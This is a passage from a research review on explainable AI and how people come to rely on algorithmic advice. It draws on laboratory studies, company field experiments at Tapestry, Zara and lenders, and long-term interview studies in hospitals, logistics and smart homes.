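The correlations with hours of use come from 67 weekly questionnaires, but at most 31 people filled them in. Someone who answers three times is likely to give similar answers each time, so the questionnaires carry less information than 67 from separate people would. In the worst case, they would be equivalent to at most 31 independent answers. With that many, a correlation of −0.40 would still be significant (p ≈ 0.03), but one of 0.30 would not (p ≈ 0.10).

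Holidays and changing shifts also made participation uneven. An average of only 15 people completed each round, and they were not always the same people. The correlations therefore mostly compare different people, and can suggest a change that did not occur in any of them. Suppose one nurse always gets half the unlearnable questions right and another always gets none. If the first is away for most of the study and the second works throughout, understanding will appear to fall as hours increase, although neither nurse has changed. Measuring use by how long people were logged in to the app makes this worse, because a phone in a pocket counts the same as one in constant use.

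The way Gebellí and colleagues classed questions could also have produced part of the fall. Once people had attended the tutorial and worked with the robot, only the two questions about how it detects things still counted as unlearnable for them. Anyone who then opened a related explanation was no longer in the unlearnable group for that question. People with many hours of use had had more chances to open one, so those of them still in the group may have been the least curious about how the robot worked, and their answers might have been poor from the start.

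Gebellí and colleagues also found less dramatic differences when they simply compared questionnaires from people who had worked with the robot for up to a week with those from people who had worked with it for at least a month. Objective understanding of unlearnable features was 0.20 in the early questionnaires and 0.17 in the later ones, while random guessing among five options would give 0.20. Subjective understanding was 0.27 in the early questionnaires and 0.45 in the later ones. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.12 for subjective understanding). The safest reading is that people understood these features no better than chance and probably became more confident that they understood them. The study doesn't establish that experience made their understanding worse.

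It also doesn't show whether the "explain me more" button helped, because everyone had it.

### When the rules change

The software in the office study and the robot on the ward worked in much the same way throughout. In *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, Rueben, Klow and colleagues (2021) built a robot that stored people's shoes during a yoga class, and deliberately changed the rules that governed its behaviour every two weeks. Over six weeks, they conducted 28 interviews with six people who used it.

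Changing a system's rules can show who is still checking their beliefs about it. If the rules never change, someone who keeps checking and someone who guessed correctly on the first day will give the same correct answers in week six. After a change, only the first is likely to notice that the old answer is wrong. Rueben and colleagues found that people differed in how quickly they updated their mental models to make better predictions, and that some experimented with the robot to see what it would do. Such experiments are easier for a yoga student, who can step in front of a shoe rack to test an idea, than for a nurse with patients waiting.

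People also borrowed ideas from mental models they already had, and some thought the robot could sense things in places where it had no visible sensors. The interviews also covered whether the robot acted on its own or someone was controlling it remotely, so the office worker who believed it was remotely controlled was asking a sensible question, even though the answer was wrong. Rueben and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for others to test, and six people are too few to show how common any of these habits are.

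A lesson about how a system works can become false when the system is updated, and someone who learned it well may be slow to give it up. A display of the features behind the current output avoids this problem because it can change with the system. No study here tested whether a good lesson makes people slower to notice an update.

### Why teaching worked and the display did not

The radio lesson and the office screens differed in how they delivered the explanation and what it covered. A teacher sat down with the radio listeners and explained the software's whole process for choosing songs. The office workers passed a screen, which named at most three inputs, on their way to ask their manager something.

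People learn little about a whole process from seeing a few inputs at a time. For example, the screen might be red with "talking detected" on Monday and red with "keyboard activity" on Tuesday. All four theories in the office study fit both days. To tell the theories apart, someone would have to look for cases in which they predict different things. If a manager types slowly and then quickly, the colour could change under a theory that compares activity with the average, but not under one that only considers whether the manager is typing. People on their way to a meeting don't run such tests, but a teacher can tell them how the system works.

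A later experiment suggests that people can learn the overall process without a teacher. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people printed explanations of up to eight song recommendations in one session. The explanations varied in how much of the system they covered and how faithfully they described it. People who received the fullest and most faithful ones had three of the four best scores for understanding. Some people also received a sheet showing the whole process as a flow chart. They seldom mentioned it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive, and those who studied the flow chart may have been the most diligent.

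In the same experiment, every participant had a complete list of the information that the software used about songs, yet at some point each assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used lyrics. Others treated one feature, such as loudness, as the only reason for a recommendation. Since participants made these mistakes with the full list in front of them and a researcher asking questions, it isn't surprising that the office workers forgot what they had read on a screen in the corridor.

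Consistent with this account, an online study by Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), *Why robots should be technical*, found that explaining the technical concepts behind a robot could improve people's mental models of it.

But the office and radio studies differed in other ways that could account for their results. Radio listeners could use what they learned to get better music, while office workers had no way to adjust the screen. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and colleagues in which people who had no direct control over a system's reasoning took very little interest in explanations of any kind. On the tests, radio listeners only had to choose the best of four options, while office workers had to describe an entire mechanism from memory. An experiment could separate the effects of teaching and content with four groups that use the same system and take the same test. A teacher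 would explain the whole process to one group and individual features to another, and the other two groups would get the same material on a screen.

A better mental model may not be enough to make people catch errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Some first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the fuller video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling well informed may have led people to trust the assistant too much.

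This result needs to be replicated, because the researchers' own pilot study with eight people suggested the opposite. Among pilot participants who had learned only how to use the assistant, 22% of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, compared with 11% among those who had also learned how it worked.

Understanding how a system works probably helps only if it lets people predict when errors are likely. Knowing how a writing assistant generates text doesn't make a spelling mistake easier to see, since the user can find it just by reading the sentence. But a nurse who knows that the ward robot treats a door as closed when it can't find a way into the room can work out that a trolley left in the doorway might set off a false alarm.

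## Field experiments in companies: do people follow advice they can understand?

When staff work with a recommendation system, their employer usually records what the system advised, what each person did and what the company earned. A few companies have also varied what their staff could see. This lets researchers study explanations in ordinary work, with real money at stake. The results don't support the simple idea that people follow advice more readily when they understand it.

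### A readable forecast and an opaque one

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. The store runs out if they send too few and is left with unsold stock if they send too many.

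For half the decisions, allocators got advice based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose a store sold 40, 50 and then 60 handbags, and the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The average is 8 + 15 + 30 = 53, which anyone can check. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Allocators had no practical way to trace how the model reached its numbers.

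Allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the readable model's and did better with it, although the two models performed about equally well. When allocators overruled the readable model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less, according to Brown's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

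To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the readable model recommended something surprising, allocators looked for the cause, pieced together how the inputs might have led to the output, and often overruled the recommendation. For example, an allocator might notice one slow week in the average, blame the weather and send extra stock, when demand was really falling. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject advice because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. The hospital staff who worked with the robot also seem to have overestimated their understanding, but here the company lost sales as a result.

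The interviews show how allocators justified their decisions but can't show that they were overconfident, since few people would describe themselves that way. The evidence for overconfidence comes from the sales figures, which suggest that these justifications were often wrong.

### Was readability the cause?

The two models also differed in what they took into account. A three-week average doesn't account for upcoming holidays. If the big November sales start next week, the average still recommends 53 handbags, and an allocator who expects to sell 100 is right to ignore it. Allocators may have rejected the readable model's advice because it left out something obvious, rather than because they could read it. This is possible even though the two models performed equally well on average, because they could have gone wrong in different weeks. But if allocators had mainly been correcting for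 holidays, their overrides should have increased sales.

Another difference was that allocators knew their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano et al. think this reassured the allocators, and attribute the higher acceptance both to this involvement and to the fact that nobody could scrutinize the model's reasoning. Because the experiment compared only these two models, it can't show how much each factor contributed.

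Research also suggests that the involvement of other people could strongly affect whether people follow advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (2025), customers of a European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker together. The banker's involvement made customers more willing to take the advice but did not improve it, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*. The overview also describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow a location recommendation when other drivers' actions contradicted it.

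The way Tapestry divided up the work matters too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes between experiments that randomise single decisions, decision-makers, or whole groups of decision-makers. Tapestry's experiment was of the first kind. If the same allocator uses both models, differences in skill between people matter less, but experience with one model can affect how they treat the other. An allocator who has just used a model that accounts for holidays may become impatient with one that doesn't, so a company that used only the readable model might find that allocators accept its advice more often.

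A cleaner test keeps the model the same and varies only what people learn about it. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a single-session experiment with 609 online workers. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 simulated days, they made their own estimate, saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two.

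| What participants saw besides the recommendation | Share of recommendations adopted |
|---|---|
| Only general information about AI | 45% |
| Why the AI recommends what it does | 46% |
| How it calculates the number, step by step | 38% |
| Both why and how | 36% |
| The AI's total profit so far, next to their own | 48% |

The paper reports 39.9% for the group that saw the steps, but the figures for that group's two halves average 37.9%, which also fits the reported significance test. The drop relative to the group in the first row was significant for people who saw both explanations (p = 0.015) but not for those who saw only the steps (p = 0.074).

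Rejecting this AI's advice was usually a mistake. Only 52 participants earned more than the AI did, and participants could have made about 10% more on average by always following its advice. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. Knowing the AI's purpose didn't have this effect, perhaps because a purpose gives people nothing to recalculate. These findings support the account of what happened at Tapestry, though a half-hour game can't show whether experienced allocators would react as strongly.

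People could also have a sensible reason to trust an opaque model more. An allocator who disagrees with a model and can see that it left out a promotion knows the model is at fault. If the allocator can't see inside, the model may have accounted for something the allocator missed. In *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Decision-Makers*, Li, Li and colleagues show mathematically that an uninterpretable AI can be more persuasive because interpretability affects how people explain a disagreement. So lower acceptance of a readable model doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. The evidence also has to show that the rejections were bad decisions, as it does in the bread experiment and, less clearly, at Tapestry.

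### Zara: making the goal readable

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied a different kind of readability over a much longer period. They analysed how managers at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara responded to price recommendations during seven clearance sales over three and a half years. One manager per country set the weekly markdowns, with help from a small committee. The pricing system forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue, but managers could overrule it.

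In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, adherence was only 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. In a typical disagreement, the manager cut a price that the system had recommended leaving unchanged.

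Managers had long judged a sale by how quickly the stock sold, but selling everything doesn't always bring in the most money. If a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 60 at €50 or all of them at €25, it earns €3,000 at the higher price and €2,500 at the lower. The longer the stock looked likely to last, the more often managers deviated from the recommended price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still setting prices to clear the stock.

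Zara tried to draw managers' attention to revenue in two steps. In summer 2011, it began to display the measure the system was maximising, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. A manager who saw 45 might not know whether that was good. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. If that was 40, the manager could tell that this sale was going better.

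All countries got both changes at the same time, so researchers couldn't compare managers who had them with managers who didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in another group over the same period. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Adherence before | Adherence after | Change |
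|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise countries | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Countries with Zara's own stores | 61% | 64% | 3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 9 points |

Adherence rose by 12 points at the franchises after they got the new display, but it also rose by three points in the other countries, perhaps because everyone was getting used to the system. Subtracting those three points gives an estimated effect of nine points for the display, assuming that adherence at the franchises would have risen by three points without it. If the franchises were already catching up for some other reason, nine is too high.

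In the real data, the first change had no significant effect. After the second, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores, roughly two thirds of the 14.6-point gap between the two groups in winter 2010.

The comparison group was not ideal, because it saw the new figures too. It consisted of managers of own-store countries, who had helped to improve the display. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca chose them because the changes were mainly meant for franchises. If two of the three points in the example came from the display, the method would subtract them by mistake, and the true effect on franchises would be 11 points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that their estimate may therefore be too low, and they call the results on the two changes preliminary.

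They also report that the second change raised adherence most where it had been lowest, by 15.3 points among franchise managers in the bottom quarter. Adherence fell by 4.7 points in the top quarter. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without any new display, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period are often closer to average in the next. This doesn't undermine the average effect, but it makes it harder to tell who benefited.

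Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers made little use of the revenue measure until they had something to compare it with. They reject the idea that the second change merely reminded managers of the system, because the first change should have done that too. This argument is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Last year's figure also works as a target, and managers may have tried harder to beat it without understanding revenue any better. The first change may also have needed more than two sales to take effect.

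Although the researchers describe the second change as improving interpretability, neither change explained the model. A manager who saw 45 this year and 40 last year still didn't know why the system recommended keeping a coat at €50. The new figures gave managers feedback on a goal. This may have been what Zara's managers needed, because many of them seem to have been trying to clear stock, whereas the system was designed to maximise revenue. If so, even a perfect explanation of how to maximise revenue wouldn't have persuaded them to follow its advice.

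In the simpler of the study's two statistical models, adherence was 1.3 percentage points higher for each earlier sale in which a country had used the system. Managers may have come to trust the system with experience. But Zara introduced it gradually, and the first countries to get it may have differed in other ways that affected adherence.

### High adherence is not the same as good decisions

The pilot gave Zara good reason to want higher adherence. Revenue also rose with adherence between 2010 and 2013, but many other things can change in a fashion company in three years. A rise in adherence alone doesn't show that decisions have improved, just as a rise in agreement alone doesn't show it in an experiment.

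Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measured how merchants' overrides affected profitability at a car parts retailer. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products.

A company that pushed for higher adherence could therefore lose money. Suppose a merchant handles 1,000 products and overrides the system on 200 of them. Each override gains $40 if the product is growing and loses $90 if it is mature. If the 200 products are split evenly between the two types, the overrides cost the company $5,000 in total. Giving up 50 overrides would raise adherence from 80% to 85%. The company would gain $4,500 if those 50 were on mature products, but lose $2,000 if they were on growing ones.

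Growing products have a short sales history, so a merchant may well know things about them that the data don't yet show. A later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) fits this account. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a chain of car-parts shops let staff adjust the forecasts that went into its stock algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. Products with less historical data were among those that benefited most. Staff in this experiment changed the algorithm's inputs, whereas people in the earlier one overrode the tool's decisions. Changing the inputs may make better use of what people know, since the algorithm still does the calculation, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

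Evidence from other industries also suggests that the value of overrides depends on who makes them and why. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that human interventions in algorithmic pricing vary widely in quality and can reduce profits. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues analysed a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to record in a database, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

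These findings suggest that explanations can help by telling people what information the model leaves out. The journal's overview describes three experiments on demand forecasting by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people tended to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions. A shop manager who always averages the two estimates will move too far from the algorithm's on an ordinary day, and not far enough on a day when only the manager knows about a street festival. Simply telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this bias. An allocator at Tapestry who learned that the three-week average ignored promotions could use that fact in the same way, and acceptance would then rightly fall in promotion weeks.

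### Loan officers who can see the reasons

Most company experiments test whether AI advice helps, rather than whether explanations do. For example, INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the delivery company Instacart, in which AI guidance improved productivity and service quality. Only one of the eight field experiments in the *Management Science* issue varied whether people saw the algorithm's reasons.

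In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's main reasons or didn't. In all four combinations, evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the reasons did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm. But their disagreements became more selective and more likely to improve the decision. The most useful disagreements came when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons shown, for instance if it recommended rejecting an applicant but listed a good repayment record as a main reason. An evaluator can notice such a conflict without knowing anything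 about machine learning.

A company that tracked only adherence would have missed this benefit. Suppose evaluators overrule the algorithm on 10 of 100 loans whether or not they see its reasons, so adherence is 90% in both cases. Without reasons, five of the overrides fix a mistake and five create one, for no net gain. With reasons, eight fix a mistake and two create one, for a net gain of six correct decisions.

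Lu also said that the collaboration reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. However, too much disagreement made decisions worse, so the findings don't suggest that loan officers should be more sceptical in general.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a similar aim but less favourable results, run at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators given either a lot of information or explanations, but not both, did not improve on the algorithm's decisions. Those given both significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed the gap between men and women. Lu and Zhang suggest that the combination made evaluators reconsider and connect the algorithm's reasons to details they had overlooked.

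The two studies differ on whether evaluators add anything when they lack either the algorithm's reasons or the extra information. In both, though, evaluators with the reasons and the extra information could do better than the algorithm. This makes sense, because extra information helps evaluators judge the reasons. For example, if the algorithm gives low income as a reason to reject an applicant, an evaluator who has only the same income figure has little basis for judging that reason, but one who can also see that the applicant has just finished university may decide that the low income is temporary.

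Explanations can lead people to make better decisions that are less profitable. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) recruited participants, rather than the lender's own staff, to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from an American lender. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. A lender that judged them only by profit would count these overrides as mistakes, although many people would consider them right. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Some employees who are paid for results may also prefer not to know the reasons for an AI's advice.

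### Fraud analysts and the choice of measure

Researchers can also make a study realistic by having professionals work through real past cases. This takes less time than a field experiment, and mistakes don't harm the company. Two studies did this with the same fraud analysts but reached different conclusions about explanations, largely because they measured success differently.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three analysts to decide whether online purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also a fraud score from a model the company was using, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which all estimate how much each feature contributed to the score.

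The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the details of the purchase. Adding the AI's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy. Without the first stage, the study would have shown that explanations helped, but not that analysts were more accurate with no AI at all. Because the explanations came last, some of the improvement could also be due to practice.

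Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and new purchases, under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. Half the purchases in the first study were fraudulent, compared with only 15% of those that analysts review in practice. At the lower rate, a flagged purchase is much less likely to be fraudulent. Suppose an analyst flags 80% of fraudulent purchases and mistakenly flags 20% of legitimate ones. If half of all purchases are fraudulent, 80% of the flagged ones are fraud. At the true rate, only 41% are, so the analyst would block more legitimate purchases than fraudulent ones.

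Amarasinghe and colleagues also let analysts pass a difficult case to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They added groups with random and irrelevant explanations, and raised the number of decisions per condition from 200 or 300 to 500.

Their most important change was to replace accuracy with money. Accuracy treats a wrongly approved $20 purchase and a wrongly blocked $2,000 one as equally bad. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

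- A wrongly blocked purchase costs its value × (β + δλ). Here β is the chance of losing the sale, λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of this purchase, and δ is the chance of losing that future spending.
- A wrongly approved fraud costs its value × α, which covers the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- Perfect decisions would earn the value of all legitimate purchases × (1 + λ).

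For example, let β be 0.5, δ 0.25, λ 1 and α 3, and suppose the legitimate purchases add up to $10,000. Blocking a legitimate $2,000 purchase costs 2,000 × 0.75 = $1,500, out of a possible $20,000, so the regret is 7.5%. Approving a fraudulent $20 purchase costs $60, or 0.3%. An explanation that helped analysts avoid approving small frauds but led them to block a few large legitimate purchases would lose the company money even though it improved their accuracy.

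With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved on the score alone, but this doesn't prove that they were useless. Even with 500 decisions in each condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be about five percentage points if analysts were right 80% of the time, and the figures come from very few people. Explanations may also have had little chance to help on this task. The company approved or rejected most purchases automatically, so analysts mainly saw those with scores in between, where the model was least certain, and explaining a score doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

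Sometimes an explanation changes how people work but not how often they accept advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that recommended changes to hospital shift plans. People welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the recommendations or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They may have been reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. An employer that recorded only accepted recommendations would not notice this change in attention until someone missed a mistake in the plan.

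## Interviews and observation after months or years of use

A company's records can show that someone overrode a recommendation, but usually not why. Researchers can interview people who have used a system for months or years to ask about their reasons and find out which explanations they still look at in routine use. However, these studies rarely compare groups, and they mostly reach people who are still using the system.

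### Planners who trusted a system with known faults

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts from Kahr's dissertation. The experts had used an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The logistics company DB Schenker gave the researchers access. The interviewees included truck drivers, and the researchers grouped the responses into recurring themes.

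The experts were clear about the system's imperfections, yet their trust in it had grown over time. This fits the laboratory finding that trust recovers after errors. Inconsistency, including frequent attempts to improve the system, disrupted the growth of trust. These changes made the system harder for the experts to understand and control.

Improvements to a system can get in the way of trust, because an update can make an experienced user's knowledge of the system's faults useless. Suppose a system draws up 100 delivery plans a day and gets eight wrong, all on routes with a ferry crossing. A planner who knows this checks the ferry routes and corrects all eight. An update then fixes the ferry routes but introduces five errors on city routes. The system's accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, but the planner is still checking the ferry routes, so the plans that reach the drivers go from 100% correct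 to 95%. This planner would probably benefit more from a short note about what the update changed than from an explanation of every plan.

The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might give a short route to a driver who has worked late all week, even if the system's plan uses less fuel. This counts as under-reliance, but a better explanation wouldn't change the planner's mind, since the planner may already agree that the system's plan is more efficient. Zara's managers also had a different goal from their system's. The company had good reason to want them to change it, but few people would say there is good reason for planners to stop looking after tired drivers.

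Interviews can reveal this kind of override, but they don't show how often it happens. People may also be more willing to say they overrode a plan out of concern for a colleague than to admit they did so because they didn't understand it.

### From dashboards to alerts

*Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018) provides the clearest evidence that people's need for information changes. IoT, the internet of things, refers to everyday devices connected to a network. Researchers equipped 12 households with do-it-yourself smart home systems for two years and studied how people kept track of what the systems were doing.

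At first, participants looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later, they preferred phones or displays around the home, and paid attention to the system only when something was going wrong. The researchers call this management by exception. They recommend that explanations of the system's behavior be socially meaningful rather than technically complete, for instance by referring to the household's routines. "The heating stayed off because everyone was out" would probably help most families more than a list of sensor readings.

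It makes sense that people would stop looking at a dashboard, since five minutes a day adds up to about 60 hours over two years. They may stop because they have learned how the system works, but they may also have lost interest once it was no longer new.

Management by exception also depends on someone noticing the exception. This is often easy in a smart home, because the room gets cold or a sensor stops responding, but an AI system that misreads a scan may give no sign of the error. If a system marks six of its ten errors as uncertain, a user who reads explanations only for outputs marked uncertain has no prompt to examine the other four. Users of such systems often have to rely on their own doubts to decide when to check.

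### Checking the answer instead of the model

In a Norwegian hospital, doubt led clinicians to ask for an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old, and they rely on experience they find hard to put into words.

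Over 18 months, the researchers conducted eight interviews with the developers, observed ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours with clinicians. Three clinicians tested the system on nine infants. They saw each prediction only after they had decided on that infant's further treatment.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. The developers then showed them the risk score alone and waited for questions. The first infant's score was 1%, and the clinicians agreed with it and asked nothing. The second infant's score was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had seen in the video, to find out "if we are thinking alike".

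The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same sign. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second window. The third infant had an overall score of 8%, but the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and decided that without other signs it was probably a coincidence.

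The graph only shows clinicians where to look, not how the model works or what it reacted to. Clinicians judge for themselves what they see there. The developers had expected clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, and an XAI specialist on the team was surprised that they didn't.

The clinicians and the system disagreed seriously about the eighth infant, whom the clinicians considered low risk but the system scored at 76%. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further, and the child "did not do very well". The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

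Sporsem and colleagues conclude that experts need to be able to test a system's output against their own assessment, but warn that such testing can create an illusion of understanding. A clinician who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk window may assume that the model based its output on the fist, when it could have used something else. Someone who believes that the model reasons as they do may then check its answers less carefully.

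Although the study was long, the clinicians saw only nine predictions from the system, and only one of these seriously conflicted with their own view. They compared the graph with a bare score, not with a heatmap or a list of features, so we don't know if it works better than those. We also don't know whether their trust was justified. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so there is a 39% chance that a random group of nine would include no cases. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants in the study, and one of these two may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. The other two authors collected and analysed all the data to reduce the risk of bias.

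Birdwatchers check an AI system's answers in much the same way. Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active Merlin users, 19 of whom used the app at least once a week. Each interview lasted about an hour. A single interview can reveal a person's current habits but not how they developed.

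Most of these users trusted the app in general, thinking it was right nine or ten times out of ten, but many still checked individual answers. They considered whether the bird was common in the area, compared their picture with the app's reference photographs, or asked other birdwatchers. When the app identified a bird by sound, one user would not record it without confirming it some other way.

Novices had more trouble checking the app's answers. One said that the app had been perfect "as far as I know", but admitted not knowing enough about birds to recognise a mistake. Years of satisfied use by such a person would be weak evidence that the app is accurate.

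Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, used the same interviews to find out what explanations people wanted. In a survey, participants were curious about nearly every aspect of the AI. But when asked, half were unwilling to go much out of their way to find out more. All the participants wanted information that would help them use the app better. Eight wanted the app to show how confident it was, and one wanted it to mark the part of a recording in which it had heard a particular bird, which is nearly what Hanne asked for.

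The researchers also showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps and similar photographs. Fourteen people said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Participants stated these intentions after spending part of an hour discussing explanations, so their answers may not predict what they would open after dozens of walks with the app.

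### Asking for reasons after several months

Staff in a cancer service came to want more detail over time, unlike the households with smart homes, who wanted less. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 12 months of routine use of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants, from a hospital system with five sites, were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

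At first, with the system in use, planning was 15% faster, the plans were slightly better and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, some staff became uneasy about how they were using the system. One said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway."

When staff asked for better explanations, the researchers added a display of what colleagues had done with a plan, when, and why. The display does not show how the model reached its output, so it is not an explanation of the AI in the usual sense. Several plans can be acceptable for the same patient, so there is often no single right answer to check against. Knowing why a colleague changed a plan may therefore be more useful than knowing how the model produced it.

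Ehsan and colleagues report that the display helped staff stay critically engaged. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the display's effect from that of a year of workshops about relying too heavily on AI. The evidence that staff lost skills, as de Jong fears, is suggestive but informal. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand, and a couple who tried it in a workshop took longer than they used to.

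The 24 interviews took place at three stages of the year, but the list of participants shows that each was with a different person. A difference between early and late interviews could therefore reflect who was interviewed. The workshops and observations provide better evidence of change, because some staff took part in several workshops.

### Stages of use or moments of doubt

| Setting | Earlier | Later |
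|---|---|---|
| Smart homes, two years | Detailed information on a dashboard | Information when something went wrong |
| Infant screening, nine infants | No questions about the score while clinicians agreed with it | Where in the video the risk was high |
| Radiation planning, 12 months | Satisfaction with faster, better plans | Colleagues' reasons for their decisions |

People in all three settings wanted different information at different points, but their needs did not all change in the same direction. Starting every system with detail and later switching to alerts would have served the radiation staff badly.

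Events during use may also matter more than the length of use. Hanne asked her question as early as the second infant, because the score conflicted with her own worry. If the second case had been as uneventful as the first, she might have asked much later. The smart home users also returned to the system when something went wrong. This suggests that explanations should be easy to find whenever an output surprises someone, whether in the first week or the third year.

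The radiation staff are an exception, because they became uneasy when nothing seemed to be wrong. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. Explanations given only when users are surprised will not reach people who have stopped being surprised. One team in the study dealt with this by betting a cup of coffee each week on what the AI would propose. Researchers use the same task, called forward simulation, to measure understanding.

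Long use can also raise questions that a new user wouldn't have, especially if the system remembers earlier conversations. In *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), people with chronic illnesses who used AI to help them tell others about their experiences valued seeing what the AI had left out. One used this to work out whether an omission came from the current conversation or from something the system had learned about them before. In *GROW* (2026), students who returned repeatedly to an AI coach came to see it as reliable because it still reflected the goals they had been working towards. For systems with this kind of memory, showing users what the AI remembers may be as useful as showing how it reasons.

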